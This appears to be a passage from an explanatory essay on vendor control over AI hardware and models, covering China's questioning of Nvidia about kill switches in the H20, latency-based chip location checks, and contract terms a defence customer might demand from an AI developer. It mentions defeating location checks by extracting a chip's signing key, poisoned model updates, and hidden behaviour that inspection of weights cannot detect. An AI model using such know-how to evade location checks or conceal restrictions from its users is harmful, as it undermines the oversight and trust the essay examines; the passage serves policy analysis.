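### China and Nvidia's chips

Buyers of AI chips have similar fears about their suppliers. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating its chips and shutting them down remotely. It did not publish evidence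 that the H20 contained either function.

Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, said they also had no kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He argued that hackers could exploit any hidden means of control, and that remote-wipe features on phones are different because the owner chooses to use them.

The American proposals concerned location more than shutdown. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location verification and to report chips that turn up somewhere other than where they should be. The bill is meant to catch smuggling into countries such as China. The White House's AI plan that July also recommended exploring location checks.

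One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shanghai. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless somebody has extracted the chip's signing key and is answering from a machine closer to the server.

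Location reporting alone does not let anyone switch off a chip, but a government that can require regular reports could later require chips to stop working when the reports stop, as with the chips described earlier that need regular permission to run. Nvidia's denial could therefore be true of the H20 and still not reassure a Chinese buyer about the next model. Nvidia later announced monitoring software, which is easier to accept because data-centre owners can choose whether to install it.

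Chinese officials also wanted companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation was useful to them whether or not they believed it. They still had reason to worry about what Washington might order Nvidia to do, whereas the Department of War worried about what Anthropic itself would decide. Any foreign customer of an American supplier has the same concern as China, and the supplier's good intentions do little to reduce it, because Anthropic opposed the June 2026 order and still had to obey it.

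An owner who keeps a chip offline will still eventually want new firmware and drivers (the software that runs the chip), which come from Nvidia and could carry new restrictions. Refusing the updates avoids those restrictions but may leave old security holes open.

### Terms to ask for

A contract could have met many of the department's concerns. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and said, "I think we are very close here." *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) reports that the department had published a guide to acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI systems in August 2025, and argues that the dispute with Anthropic exposed a conflict in the department's strategy for acquiring those rights.

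A customer that wants no vendor switch should first secure the right to inspect the system. Its engineers should be able to examine the software that runs the model, list every outside connection and administrator account, and operate the system with the network unplugged. Examining the weights would reveal much less, because nobody can reliably detect hidden behavior by reading billions of numbers.

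The inspection has to cover every company involved. Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov, but the partner whose platform it ran on presumably could. The customer should also insist on holding the key to any encrypted weights, and refuse the weights if the developer can disable the key. The developer then can no longer revoke access and has to rely on the customer to protect the weights, which are the developer's most valuable file. An army has experience guarding secrets, but it also attracts more skilled spies than most businesses do.

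The second term gives the customer time, for example 60 days, to test each new version before using it. The developer should state what it changed in training, including any new refusals, and promise that it has added no undisclosed restrictions. That promise would address the fear of a poisoned update. A court could award damages if the developer broke the promise, though money would not repair a failed operation. The developer also has to accept that a customer may spend two months running a faulty version that everyone else has already replaced.

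The right to refuse an update does little to protect the customer if the developer can end support for the old version the next day. The contract should therefore let the customer keep each version for a fixed time and require the developer to support it throughout. If a developer releases a new model every three months and lets the customer keep each one for two years, it may have to support eight versions at once, and it should charge for that. It also has to accept that its newest safeguards will reach this customer late or never.

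An orderly exit matters most when the two sides have fallen out. The customer needs a licence to keep running its last version for a set period after either side ends the contract, and help moving to another supplier. Six months would match the period the department chose for itself. The developer gives up its strongest bargaining threat, which is to cut off service suddenly. It may also spend those months supplying a customer whose plans it opposes, so the contract should specify whether the usage limits apply until the period ends.

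Those limits need enforcement that does not depend on a switch. An auditor with the right security clearance, perhaps from the department's inspector general, could review the risk scores that Claude Gov records and investigate suspicious patterns. The auditor could then tell both sides whether the department had kept to the agreed uses, without showing Anthropic any prompts. If the auditor found a serious breach, Anthropic could sue or withhold the next version. The review could not stop an operation because it would happen afterwards, though the department might still call it another attempt at a veto.

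The developer would still be trusting somebody else to detect misuse, and would never find out about it if the auditor were careless or the pattern didn't show up in the scores. That risk may be acceptable with a public body that answers to courts and a legislature, but it would have been reckless to take it with the studio behind the fake dating profiles. Before granting these terms, a developer should know who the customer is, who oversees it, and what that overseer can do if the customer breaks its promises.
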